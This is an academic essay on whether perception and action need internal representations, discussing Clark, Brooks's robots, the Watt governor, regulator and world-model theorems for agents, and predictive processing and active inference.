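Clark also thinks that perception and action are often too closely connected for a boundary between them to be useful. One of his examples is an experiment by Thach and colleagues (1992), in which people threw darts while wearing lenses that shifted the scene sideways. They missed at first but improved with practice. The improvement did not carry over to the other hand, or to underarm throws with the same hand. Clark infers that it is misleading to think of perception as a general-purpose system that passes its results to an independent action system.

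However, the result may support the opposite view. If the lenses had changed how people saw the board, we would expect every kind of throw to improve. Clark notes that the participants did not perceive the scene shift as they adapted. The simplest explanation is that they learned to throw differently in response to what they saw. The experiment still shows that the connection between seeing and throwing can be specific to one movement.

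Better evidence that perception depends on action comes from two studies that Mandik describes, by Lenay and colleagues (1997) and Hanneton and colleagues (1999). Participants moved a pen across a tablet to explore a shape they could not see. A device on one fingertip gave a stimulus whenever the pen was over part of the shape. People who controlled the pen could identify the shapes, but people who passively received the same kind of stimulation could not. A touch on the fingertip does not by itself show whether a line is straight or curved, so the people who controlled the pen must also have used information about how they were moving.

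This means that an account of perception has to include movement, but there may still be a boundary between perception and action. If the information came from sensory feedback from the arm, the movement only supplied more input, and a defender of the classical sandwich can accept that people often move in order to see.

Hurley's attack on the sandwich seems to go further than Clark's. According to Drayson, Hurley appears to hold that nothing can perceive unless it is also an agent. Because Hurley relies on empirical evidence, Drayson suggests that she means this is necessary given the laws of nature, not in every possible world. Clark's conclusion requires neither kind of necessity. Even if a creature could see without being able to act, the three-part division might still be a bad way to explain creatures that do both.

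### How much of perception is action-neutral

How well a few well-understood cases support a general conclusion depends on how typical they are, and Clark gives a reason to doubt that these are typical. He concedes on page 152 of *Being There* that if a creature needs the same information for many activities, or for an open-ended range of them, it will often be efficient to use a more action-neutral code.

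Suppose an animal has to respond to ten kinds of object, and can respond to each in ten ways, depending on its needs. If it uses a separate routine for every combination, it needs 10 × 10 = 100 routines. If it first registers the object in a neutral code, it needs ten routines to produce the code and ten to use it, or 20 in total. With only one way of responding, the direct method needs ten routines and the neutral code needs 11. A neutral code therefore takes more routines than direct links when an animal has few options, but quickly takes fewer as the options multiply.

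Clark nevertheless suggests that the vast majority of fast, fluent everyday problem-solving may depend on action-oriented representations. Saidel finds this hard to reconcile with the concession, because we use the representations that perception produces to govern more than one action. By Clark's reasoning, most of these representations should therefore be action-neutral.

Clark could reply that using one scene for many actions is different from using one internal state for many actions. Someone who drinks from a cup, moves it off some papers and then describes it to a friend might look at it afresh each time and form a different representation for each purpose, as researchers in animate vision recommend. But with their eyes closed, they can still point to the cup, reach for it or say what colour it is, which looking again can't explain. They might have stored a separate representation for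 each task in advance, but since they didn't know which task would come up, a shared one seems more likely. Saidel's objection is therefore strong for people, whose possible actions are open-ended, and weaker for animals with a small, fixed repertoire.

If Saidel is right, Clark's conclusion should be limited to fast and practised behaviour. The division into perception, cognition and action is a poor default for explaining that behaviour, which may have no stage of neutral description, but it may be a reasonable starting point for explaining how someone uses a single glance to answer a question, avoid an obstacle or change a plan.

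Scientists also need an alternative to the division. The roboticist Rodney Brooks builds robots out of behaviours that each connect sensing to action, without a separate planner or learner. Herbert works this way. One routine makes the robot wander around, and another stops it when something is in front of it. If Herbert's cameras detect a table-like outline, a further routine sweeps the table with a laser. If that reveals the outline of a can, the robot turns until the can is straight ahead, so that the arm only has to search directly in front of the robot. Dividing Herbert into behaviours explains more about how it collects cans than dividing it into a perceiver, a thinker and an actor would.

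Even so, each of Herbert's routines has one part that detects and another that moves something. One can give up separate stages for the whole system and still treat detection and control as different roles, which a single state may or may not combine. Clark leaves room for this by listing among the outstanding questions whether the embodied approach loses sight of the differences between perception, reason and action and, if it does not, how to reconstruct them.

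### Representations that Clark keeps

In his reply to the symposium, Clark defends what he calls minimal representationalism, which combines the study of how bodies and environments interact with a search for internal states that have content. He argues against doing without such states, mainly because people can think about things that are absent or do not exist. He suggests that this ability may have begun with circuits that predict the feedback from a movement.

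John Sutton, another contributor to the symposium, doubts that thinking about an absent thing requires an internal stand-in that already exists. Someone who remembers a hot afternoon may piece the memory together on the spot from scattered traces and present cues. Clark replies that his view allows the stand-in to form only when the person needs it, as long as it then helps to explain what the person does. He also concedes that complex internal activity without identifiable contents might conceivably serve the same purpose, although he thinks stand-ins are the more practical solution.

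Metatoto, Lynn Andrea Stein's successor to the robot Toto, shows how far action-oriented representations can go in dealing with absent things. Toto could return only to places it had already visited. Metatoto could also take in a floor plan and use it to stimulate its sensing system as if it were moving through the building. It built its usual kind of map from this imaginary journey. Once Stein reconnected the real sensors and motors, it could find its way to places it had never been.

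Clark doubts that this method extends to every kind of thought. He gives the example of whether gun manufacturers should be legally liable if they knowingly make more guns than the legal market can absorb. This question involves ideas such as responsibility and acceptable risk, and it is hard to see how anyone could reason about them using only imagined movements and sensations. Clark therefore faces what he calls a mild dilemma. The more abstract the subject, the less simulated sensing and acting seem able to explain, unless one stretches the idea of simulation until it hardly differs from the traditional account.

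Clark's solution is to explain the most abstract human thought partly by public language. He suggests that truly action-neutral representations may be rare in living things, and that creatures have them more or less exactly when they have a rich public language. Words are symbols that people can use for any purpose, and written symbols let them do things they could not do in their heads. Most people cannot multiply 777 by 444 mentally, but with pen and paper they can break the problem into simple steps, such as 7 times 4.

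It is plausible that language greatly extends action-neutral thought, but Clark's stronger claim conflicts with the evidence from animals. Tolman and Honzik's rats stored information about a maze before they had a use for it. Saidel adds that if rats do have maps in their heads, they can give up one way of reaching a goal and try another. Information that an animal can store without acting on it, and later use to choose between routes, is close to action-neutral, and rats have no public language.

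## Whether control needs an internal model

Many systems control things well without any obvious description of what they control. Some philosophers and roboticists have concluded that much intelligent behaviour needs no internal representations. But control theorists and AI researchers have published proofs that are supposed to show that a system can only be good at control if it contains a model of what it controls.

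### The case against representation

The best-known example of control without representation is the Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine's speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle with hinged arms, each with a heavy ball on the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and the arms partly close the engine's valve. If the engine runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

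Once the spindle is turning at a steady rate ω, the angle θ between each arm and the vertical satisfies

cos θ = g / (lω²),

where l is the length of the arm and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The faster the spindle turns, the wider the angle.

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder contrasted this device with an imaginary computational governor, which would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to move the valve, move it, and start again. It would need internal states that stand for the speed and the size of the error. Watt's governor does the same job without any of these steps, and van Gelder suggested that cognition might work more like Watt's governor than like a computer.

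Van Gelder denied the obvious suggestion that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. The equation above holds only once the system has settled, because the arms take time to respond when the speed changes. He also pointed out that the speed and the angle affect each other at the same time. As Clark reports the argument, representation is too one-way to describe such a relationship. Two linked equations, in which each quantity helps to determine how the other changes, describe it better. Clark compares this to ballroom dancing, where each partner's movements continuously shape the other's.

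Finger-wagging provides a human example. People can wag their two index fingers slowly either in phase or out of phase, but above a certain speed they can only do so in phase. The lecture slides *Representation II*, by the philosopher William Bechtel, give the standard mathematical model of this, which uses the function

V = −a cos φ − b cos 2φ,

where φ is the difference in phase between the fingers, and b/a gets smaller as the fingers move faster. Stable patterns correspond to valleys in V. There is always a valley at φ = 0, where the fingers are in phase. At φ = 180°, where they are out of phase, the curvature of V is 4b − a, so there is a valley only while b/a is greater than 1/4. The model therefore predicts that the out-of-phase pattern will disappear as the fingers speed up, and nothing in it stands for the fingers or the world. But the model describes only the overall pattern of movement.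 It leaves open how the brain produces that pattern, and whether representations are involved.

In his 1991 article "Intelligence without Representation", the roboticist Rodney Brooks made a similar argument from engineering, that a robot can use the world itself as its best model by sensing again whenever it needs information. Herbert, the can-collecting robot, largely worked this way. But the robot Toto used a map because it had to return to places beyond the range of its sensors.

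The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin defend radical enactivism, the view that basic perception and action involve no content. They accept that organisms respond to things that reliably correlate with their surroundings, and that evolution can explain what those responses are aimed at. But they argue that neither correlation nor biological function gives an internal state a condition under which it would be true or accurate. In their view, content appears only with shared practices such as language. This directly challenges theories like Millikan's, and whether it succeeds depends on whether a malfunction is enough to make an internal state inaccurate.

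Bechtel replies to van Gelder that the angle of the governor's arms does represent the engine's speed, because the governor uses it that way. The linkage can set the valve correctly only because the angle varies with the speed. An engineer explaining why the governor has arms would mention this relationship between angle and speed.

Bechtel's reply deals well with the point about mutual influence. A helmsman who steers by a compass changes the ship's heading, which changes the compass reading, which affects how he steers, yet the compass still represents the heading. The lag in the arms does not show that the angle represents nothing, either, since a slow thermometer still represents the temperature. However, the reply does not answer Ramsey's objection that a state like this may only relay a cause, as a gear wheel does. Bechtel accepts in his slides that on his account representations are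 nearly everywhere, since every control system needs information about what it controls. He thinks this fits the way neuroscientists use the word. But if he is right, we learn little about whether a brain thinks by discovering that it contains representations.

### Weak and strong stand-ins

Clark thinks those arguing about the governor overlook the main reason for believing in internal representations. Nobody in this debate denies that people, who can think about absent friends and next year's holiday, represent the world. The question is whether they do so with internal states that stand in for those things. Clark distinguishes two kinds of stand-in.

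A weak stand-in carries information about something, and the system uses it to control behaviour. Clark's example is a group of neurons in a rat's parietal cortex that encode which way the rat's head is facing and help it run through mazes. A strong stand-in can also control appropriate behaviour when the thing it stands for is absent or does not exist. Counting the windows of a former home from memory seems to require strong stand-ins.

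The governor's arm angle is at most a weak stand-in, because the engine's speed drives it continuously. Clark argues that the same is true of all the examples van Gelder's argument relies on. These examples show that a system can respond to something present without a strong stand-in, but not that it could deal with something absent without one.

An opponent can answer that thinking about absent things is only a small part of intelligent behaviour, most of which is more like dancing than like planning a holiday. Clark agrees that real-time interaction came first in evolution, but he denies that this makes other kinds of thought marginal. He also thinks the circuits that predict the feedback from a movement connect real-time interaction with thinking about absent things.

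Clark's example is reaching for an object. The brain uses signals from the arm to keep track of where the arm is, but he cites evidence that these signals take at least 200 to 500 milliseconds to affect the movement. Researchers estimated the delay by disrupting the signals with vibrators strapped to people's tendons and timing how long the arm's movement took to change. A hand moving at one metre per second would travel 20 to 50 centimetres in that time. Yet people make corrections that seem to depend on such feedback within the first 70 milliseconds of a reach.

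Chemical plants have a similar problem with delayed feedback, and engineers often solve it with an emulator, also called a forward model. An emulator uses the system's previous state and a copy of the latest commands to predict the feedback that should arrive later. The controller can use this prediction instead of waiting. Clark reports evidence that circuits involving the cerebellum make such predictions for the arm.

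The philosopher Rick Grush suggested that the same circuits can run while the arm is still. A person could then rehearse a movement by issuing imaginary commands and receiving imaginary feedback. This would help explain why mental rehearsal improves performance in sports, and why the cerebellum is active when people imagine moving. Bechtel's slides describe a robot called Murphy that learned a model of its arm by watching the results of its own movements. It could use the model in place of feedback, and to predict the results of movements it had not tried.

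The timing of an early correction does not prove that the brain predicted anything, because some stretch reflexes adjust muscles in well under 100 milliseconds. Grush's suggestion about imagery is more important for the dispute over representation, because feedback cannot guide a movement that is only imagined. If the same circuit supports both reaching and imagining, it is a strong stand-in for the arm, even though it normally controls the arm.

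An emulator's output is a description. If someone straps a weight to a person's wrist, the arm will not move as the emulator predicts, and the error is in the prediction. Grush reserves the word "representation" for states that a system can use offline, and calls the others "presentations". Bechtel notes that, awkwardly, a specification of the arm's goal would presumably not count as a representation, because it is not part of the emulator. Like several of the tests that Ward criticises, Grush's test suits descriptions better than commands.

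### A controller that stores the disturbance

A very simple controller can contain a state that seems to describe the world and to be part of a command. Suppose a ferry is trying to stay on a straight line while a current pushes it sideways. Let x be its distance from the line, d the speed of the current, and u the sideways speed that the controller asks the ferry's thruster to provide. The controller measures x and keeps one number in memory, z. Writing a prime for a rate of change, the whole system is

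x′ = u + d,
u = −x − z,
z′ = x.

The ferry's sideways speed is the thruster's speed plus the current's. The controller pushes back in proportion to the present error x and the stored number z, and z grows while the ferry is on the positive side of the line.

Suppose d = 2, and both x and z start at zero. The current pushes the ferry off its line, so z rises to about 2.3, then falls back and settles. The system can be at rest only if z′ = 0, which requires x = 0, and x′ = 0, which requires u = −2. So the system settles at x = 0 and z = 2, with the ferry back on its line. The number in memory now equals the speed of the current, although the controller has never measured the current.

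Without z, the controller would use u = −x and the ferry would settle at x = 2, because the controller would push against the current only when the ferry was off the line. The stored number z lets the controller keep pushing when the error is zero.

So z equals the disturbance, and −z is the part of the command that cancels it. Three changes to the example help show what kind of state z is.

- **The current increases to 3.** The ferry drifts and the controller raises z until it reaches 3. The mismatch between z and the current leads to a change in z, as one would expect if z were a description.
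- **The thruster loses half its power.** The first equation becomes x′ = u/2 + d, and z now settles at 4, although the current is still 2. The stored number tracks the command needed to cancel the current, and this equals the current's speed only if the thruster does exactly what the controller asks.
- **The position sensor sticks at zero once the ferry has settled.** The number stays at 2 and the controller goes on cancelling the current. But if the current then stops, the thruster drives the ferry off its line indefinitely.

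It is more natural to say that z registers how much correction the circumstances require than to say simply that it describes the current or to call it only a command. When the thruster lost power, z changed, but a gauge that measured the current would not have changed its reading. Calling z only a command would also be odd, since the controller keeps revising it to fit the circumstances. Because its information is already in the form of a response, z is a simple example of an action-oriented representation, if it is a representation at all. The stuck sensor shows that z can do its job without continuous input, which the governor's arms cannot, but the controller cannot use z to try out a different current.

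### What the regulator theorems prove

The ferry's controller illustrates the internal model principle, which the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. They considered linear systems in which the controller must bring the error to zero for every disturbance of a certain kind, even if the system's parameters change slightly. They proved that such a controller must use feedback from the error and contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbances.

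In this theorem, a "model" is a part of the controller that can change over time in the same way as the disturbance. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) gives integrators and resonators as examples. The ferry's stored number is an integrator, since it adds up the error over time. A steady current obeys d′ = 0, and once the error is gone the stored number obeys z′ = 0, so the controller has a copy of the current's dynamics. If the current grew steadily, so that d = t, this controller would always leave the ferry one unit off its line. The controller would need an oscillator with the same frequency to cancel a current that swung back and forth regularly.

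The theorem therefore concerns the pattern of change that a controller can reproduce. The steadiness of the current is built into the controller's structure, but the current's strength on a particular day appears only in the value of z.

The Watt governor, van Gelder's favourite example, is not a counterexample to Francis and Wonham's theorem, because the theorem is about controllers that leave no error at all, and the governor leaves some. With a heavier load the engine needs more steam, so the valve must stay wider open, which requires the arms to hang lower and the engine to settle at a slightly lower speed. In this respect the governor is like the ferry's controller without z. It does show that a device can control something fairly well without an internal model in Francis and Wonham's sense.

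Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, examine a later and more general version by Hepburn and Wonham. In this version a controller models its environment if there is a function ν that assigns a controller state to each environment state, leaves no controller state out, and satisfies

ν(next state of e) = next state of ν(e)

for every environment state e. The controller then behaves like a simplified copy of the environment. The theorem needs four assumptions:

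1. The environment changes by itself, and nothing the controller does affects it.
2. From any starting point, the system eventually reaches its target states and stays there.
3. Once it is there, the controller no longer responds to its input.
4. Once it is there, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system.

The ferry's controller fits these assumptions reasonably well, although it approaches its target without quite reaching it. Many good controllers do not fit them. If random gusts keep pushing a ferry about and its controller only has to keep it within a metre of the line, the controller must go on responding to its input, which violates the third assumption. Baltieri and colleagues also find the fourth assumption hard to motivate. Without it, they can prove only that the controller models the whole system, including itself.

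A more famous but weaker theorem comes from the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 paper "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." In their setting, a system is in some state S, a regulator responds with R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. A regulator is good if it minimizes the entropy H(Z), making the outcome as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest good regulators always respond to a given state in the same way. The response is therefore a function h from S to R, and they call the regulator a model because of this function.

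Suppose the weather is either hot or cold, and a device can either heat or cool a house. If the device heats on cold days and cools on hot days, the house is always comfortable, so the outcome has zero entropy. That rule is the device's model of the weather.

There are several problems with calling this a proof of the title:

- As Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out, the result covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex, and not every good regulator.
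- A predictable outcome need not be a good one. If we classify outcomes only as "comfortable" and "uncomfortable", a device that cools on cold days and heats on hot days also produces zero entropy.
- The function h may be constant. If a cellar stays at the same temperature in all weathers, the simplest regulator does nothing in any weather, and doing nothing counts as a model of the weather.

People still take the title literally. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), for instance, accepts that effective regulation requires an internal model and argues only that having one does not make a system conscious.

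Virgo and colleagues replace the theorem with one that does cover every good regulator, by changing what "model" means. They define a good regulator as one that can keep itself and its environment within a set of acceptable states indefinitely, given a suitable starting point. They show that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently as it receives input. To do this, the observer picks a set of acceptable joint states that the system never leaves once it has entered. The observer then interprets each state of the regulator as a belief that the environment is in one of the states that can accompany it in that set. For the ferry, each settled state has x = 0 and z = d, so an observer can interpret a controller with z = 2 as certain that the current is 2.

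Virgo and colleagues admit that such interpretations can be trivial. A doorstop keeps a door open, so it too has a model of its environment, but it has only one state and its "belief" never changes. By contrast, a detective who eliminates suspects one at a time has beliefs that depend on the evidence. They stress that the observer chooses which goal and beliefs to attribute to the regulator, although the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real.

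A radical enactivist could accept this theorem, since the theorem's models result from an organism's dynamics and are not needed to explain those dynamics. For the same reason, the theorem does not meet Ramsey's challenge of saying what an internal state does in a system that makes it a representation.

### General agents and their world models

A system with a single target may need only an integrator or a set of arms. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask what an agent must have learned if it can pursue many different goals. Researchers use "world model" loosely. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), the term covers learned simulators, video generators, and models that predict observations and actions together. Richens and colleagues use it more precisely, for an estimate of how likely each action is to lead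 from one state to another.

They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and that the agent can reach any state from any other, always sees which state it is in, and has at least two actions available. The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. The goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

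The agent must also be competent. For every goal of depth n or less, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability, where δ is its failure rate. Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's behaviour determines an estimate P̂ such that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

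If P = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.07. The bound shrinks as n grows, so the behaviour of even an agent that often fails must encode an accurate model, if the agent can handle long enough goals.

The proof works by giving the agent choices that amount to bets. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.7, and a robot has a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can turn left and then press the button ten times, with the door opening at most r times, or turn right and then press it ten times, with the door opening more than r times. The robot's first turn shows which outcome it is betting on. If r = 6, the probability of at most six openings is about 0.35, so a perfect agent turns right. If r = 7, the probability of at most seven is about 0.62, so it turns left. An observer who sees the robot switch between r = 6 and r = 7 can infer that the door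 opens about 70 per cent of the time. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise.

Short-sighted agents are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve immediately after its first action, its behaviour places no limit on what any particular probability could be. Such an agent only has to pick the action most likely to work, which it can do without estimating how likely that is.

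Richens and colleagues conclude that a general agent must learn a world model, contrary to what Brooks's approach suggests. They tested their method for extracting this model from an agent in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not strictly apply, but the average error of the extracted model still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

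The implications for internal states are less clear. The authors say they have proved that the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. In principle, the policy could be a vast table that lists the right action for every goal and history. An observer could extract the door's probability from the table by the same method, but no entry would stand for that probability, and no process would use it. The method uses only behaviour, unlike attempts to find world models inside networks. So the theorem shows that a competent general agent must contain certain information, but not that any internal state has that information as its content.

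*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or cannot see the whole state of the environment, provided that δ is less than 1/2. Surprisingly, the result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. But if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent would not need to know the underlying world.

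Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that the competence assumption is too strong. They prove that, for any δ below 1, a suboptimal agent that chooses actions based only on its goal and the current state will do worse than δ allows on some goal, perhaps a very deep one. They therefore test transitions one at a time and obtain a guarantee only for those that pass.

In one of their experiments, an agent had to find its way through a maze with 625 states. When they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, the agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the test, it often got stuck in loops. Whoever runs the test must already have a good estimate of the true probability, which is an important limitation. Lu and colleagues also prove that if an agent performs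 badly, there is a false model of the world under which its behaviour would count as good. An observer therefore cannot tell from behaviour alone whether the agent has a bad model or plans badly with a good one.

For an agent with only one goal, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate exactly how much its behaviour reveals. Suppose that an observer initially regards every possible environment as equally likely, and then learns which policy is best for obtaining some reward. If there are n states and m actions, the observer gains

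n log₂ m bits

of information about the environment. With 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits. A complete description of the same environment would have to specify 1,900 independent probabilities, so the optimal policy leaves nearly everything about the environment open.

This result has a weakness similar to that of Conant and Ashby's theorem. A policy of taking the same action in every state also provides 46 bits if the observer knows it is optimal. The information comes partly from this knowledge, so it need not correspond to anything that varies inside the agent. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form an internal model would take.

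### Models that keep only what matters for choosing

Some AI systems plan with an explicit model, but the model is not trained to describe the world fully. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learned to play chess, Go and Atari games with such a model. Its designers trained the model to predict rewards, the value of positions and the moves worth considering, but not to reconstruct the board or the screen. *K-PWM* (Rajkumar, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes newer robot-control systems, such as TD-MPC2, that similarly learn how their internal states change, and what rewards and values follow, without reconstructing observations.

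In 2020 Christopher Grimm and colleagues gave a precise account of what such a model has to get right. Let v be a function that assigns a value to each state, and let γ be a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. A model with reward r̃ and predicted next state s̃ is value equivalent to the real environment, for a given set of policies and value functions, if

r̃ + γE[v(s̃)] = r + γE[v(s)]

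for every policy and value function in the set. Here r is the real reward, s is the real next state, and E is the average over what might happen when the agent follows the policy.

Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability, and A is worth 0 and B is worth 10. A model that predicts that the action always leads to a third state, C, worth 5, gives the action the correct expected value. The prediction is false, because C never occurs, but an agent that used this model would make this choice as well as one with a perfect model.

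This creates a problem for theories in which a state's content depends on its use. If the agent uses the prediction only to work out how good the action is, then under such a theory the prediction might mean "this action is worth 5", which is true, rather than "C will happen next", which is false. We cannot tell which it means from the agent's choices, since both readings fit them equally well.

The difference matters if the agent's goals change. If A is now worth 10 and B and C are worth nothing, the action is still worth 5, but the model predicts a value of 0. Grimm and colleagues proved that as the set of policies and value functions grows, fewer models remain value equivalent, until only an accurate model of the environment is left. This agrees with Richens and colleagues' result for agents with many goals, and with Clark's concession that a creature with many uses for the same information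 will often do better with an action-neutral code.

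## Predictions that are also motor commands

Clark later turned to a theory on which one kind of internal state, a prediction, guides both perception and action. Colombo, Irvine and Stapleton (2019) explain in *Andy Clark and His Critics* that he now thinks a few principles unify the mind's tricks, because the brain is a many-layered prediction machine. His earlier work might suggest that the mind is a collection of different tricks.

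Philosophers call this theory predictive processing. It holds that the brain has a generative model, which predicts the sensory signals that different causes in the world would produce. Higher levels of the brain send predictions to lower levels, which send back the prediction error, the difference between the predicted signal and the actual one. *Active inference and speech motor control* (Bradshaw, Press and Davis, 2026) gives the example of someone who sees a shape approaching in a park and predicts a dog. If the details don't fit, the brain can reduce the error by revising its prediction to a fox, which is called perceptual inference. The brain can also reduce an error by acting to make the input match the prediction. This is called active inference, which is also the name of a wider theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed.

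### Moving an arm by predicting its position

Suppose a person's elbow is bent at 10 degrees, but the brain predicts the sensations of an elbow bent at 30 degrees. The brain can revise its prediction to 10 degrees and so perceive where the arm is, or the prediction can cause the muscles to bend the elbow to 30 degrees.

Parr, Ramstead and Friston (2025), in *Priors and proprioceptive predictions*, describe how a prediction could produce the movement. The prediction travels down to the spinal cord, where it is compared with signals from sensors in the muscle. The difference drives motoneurons, and the muscle contracts until the signals match the prediction. The prediction works as the set point of a reflex, like the setting on a thermostat. Some other theories of movement need an inverse model to work out the muscle commands that would achieve a goal. In active inference, the reflex takes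 the place of this model. Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012), in *Predictions not commands*, conclude that the motor cortex sends the spinal cord predictions rather than commands.

The same error could lead to either response, so something has to decide between them. The theory's answer is precision, the weight that the brain gives to a signal according to its estimated reliability. A simplified version of the example shows how this works. Let m be the predicted angle and x the actual angle, and assume that the sensors report x correctly. Then

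m′ = −a(m − x),
x′ = b(m − x),

where a is the weight of the error in revising the prediction and b is its weight in driving the reflex. The two angles approach each other and meet at

(10a + 30b) / (a + b).

If a = 9 and b = 1, they meet at 12 degrees, so the prediction changes a lot and the arm hardly moves. If a = 1 and b = 9, they meet at 28 degrees. The arm reaches 30 degrees only if a = 0, when the error has no effect on the prediction.

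Changing the weights also lets the brain use a prediction without acting on it. Bradshaw and colleagues explain that when people watch someone else move, their brains may make the same predictions about muscles and joints as when they move their own bodies. The observers keep still because those predictions have very little weight.

The evidence that motor commands are predictions is mostly indirect. Adams and colleagues point out that the connections from the motor cortex to the spinal cord resemble the top-down connections in the visual system, which on this theory carry predictions. But a similarity in wiring does not show whether a signal is a prediction or an instruction. Studies of speech might provide a better test, since active inference implies that speakers need proprioception, the sense of where their muscles and joints are. Experimenters have numbed people's mouths and found effects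 on speech that ranged from negligible to significant. Bradshaw and colleagues note that the numbing probably left proprioception intact, so these experiments do not settle the question. They also describe two rival models of speech in which motor commands are distinct from sensory predictions, though speakers can still use errors in those predictions to correct themselves.

### A false description or a command

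When the elbow is at 10 degrees, a prediction that it is at 30 degrees seems to be false. Parr and colleagues say that "prediction" here means an ongoing estimate of the present signal, not a forecast. The reflex could not work otherwise, because it compares the prediction with the current signal from the sensors.

Alternatively, the prediction may be a command. If someone holds the elbow at 10 degrees, the muscles keep pulling towards the predicted 30. The prediction also meets Ward's criterion for a directive representation, since it can bring the elbow to the same angle through stronger or weaker contractions, depending on what the hand is carrying. On this reading, the prediction is not false at the start, just as a thermostat's setting of 20 degrees is not false when the room is colder.

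The reflex uses the prediction as a target, and the prediction resists revision because that is how it produces movement. This is a better reason to call it a command than its high precision, which would not be enough alone. A person who ignores all the evidence against a belief still has a belief, and it may be false.

A different consumer might use the same prediction as a description. Mandik's robot kept a copy of its commands to record where its sensor was pointing. Active inference doesn't use such copies, because the commands are already predictions of sensations. But if another part of the brain used the 30-degree prediction to judge where the hand was, that judgment would be wrong until the arm arrived. The prediction would then be both a description and a command, like the hen's food call, which is a pushmi-pullyu representation. But it would become true only once the arm had carried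 out the command, whereas the hen's call can be true before the chicks obey it.

### The objection from belief and desire

Some defenders of predictive processing apply this account to motives as well as movements. In *Beyond desire?*, Clark argues that desires are webs of prior "beliefs". On this view, a hungry rat expects not to be hungry, so it expects to press a lever, and this second expectation causes it to press.

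Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, object that treating motor commands as predictions loses the difference in direction of fit between beliefs and desires. Someone reaching for a mug has to keep track of where their hand is now and also aim for where it should end up, and one state cannot do both at once. Precision does not solve the problem, because giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to the evidence that could revise it. A prediction that works as a desire therefore cannot also work as a belief that responds to evidence. Yet people can monitor a reach and correct it while their hand is still moving. Yon and colleagues add that people with drug addictions can expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel compelled to take it.

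Klein raises a related problem about learning, which Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum explain with an example in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*. Suppose the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" makes a person drink. The prediction has to resist contrary evidence, or a long period of thirst without water would weaken it. But it has to change if she learns that the water is contaminated. A theory that separates desires from beliefs can explain this more easily, because she can stop wanting the water without changing her other beliefs.

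Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, reply that the objection overlooks the difference between models of motor control, which need not include desires, and models of decision-making, which have terms that correspond to what an agent wants and how much. Their simulations include an agent that leaves a dark room for different reasons. The dark room is a standard problem for predictive processing, because a creature that only wanted to avoid surprises should be happy to stay there.

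An example based on one from Junker and colleagues shows how the terms differ. An agent wants to see red, but it is in a room where everything is blue. Let P(o) measure how strongly it prefers an outcome o, with P(red) = 0.9 and P(blue) = 0.1. Let Q(o) be the probability it gives to that outcome if it takes a certain action. One part of the action's score is

Σ Q(o) ln P(o),

summed over the possible outcomes. If the agent is sure that staying means seeing blue, staying scores ln 0.1 ≈ −2.3. If it thinks that the next room is equally likely to be red or blue, going there scores about −1.2, so it goes. The full score also rewards actions that provide information. If every room turns out to be blue, the agent learns to expect blue, but P does not change. It can expect one thing and want another.

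The theory's defenders often call P a "prior belief" too. Junker and colleagues argue that the name matters less than how the agent uses and updates P. They criticise a model by Sajid and colleagues in which the agent learns its preferences from how often it observes each outcome. When that agent met obstacles more often than its goal, it came to prefer the obstacles.

The reply succeeds, but it gives up the claim that one kind of state can serve as both belief and desire. The two sides then nearly agree, since Yon and colleagues allow that some levels of the brain may not distinguish beliefs from desires. A single prediction might be enough to control a reflex, while choosing what to do requires separate states. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper about agency in AI systems, suggests that separate terms for beliefs and desires also make an artificial agent's behaviour easier to explain, because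 one can trace an odd choice to a mistaken belief or an unusual preference. This advantage depends on designers building the terms in.

### Simulated bacteria that learn what their actions do

An agent also has to learn its model while acting, and its actions affect what it can learn. *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* (Tschantz, Seth and Buckley, 2020) studied this with simulated bacteria looking for the source of a chemical. At each step, a bacterium sensed only whether the concentration rose or fell in the direction it was facing. It could run forwards or tumble to face a random direction. It started with random beliefs about how these actions would change what it sensed, and had to learn the real probabilities.

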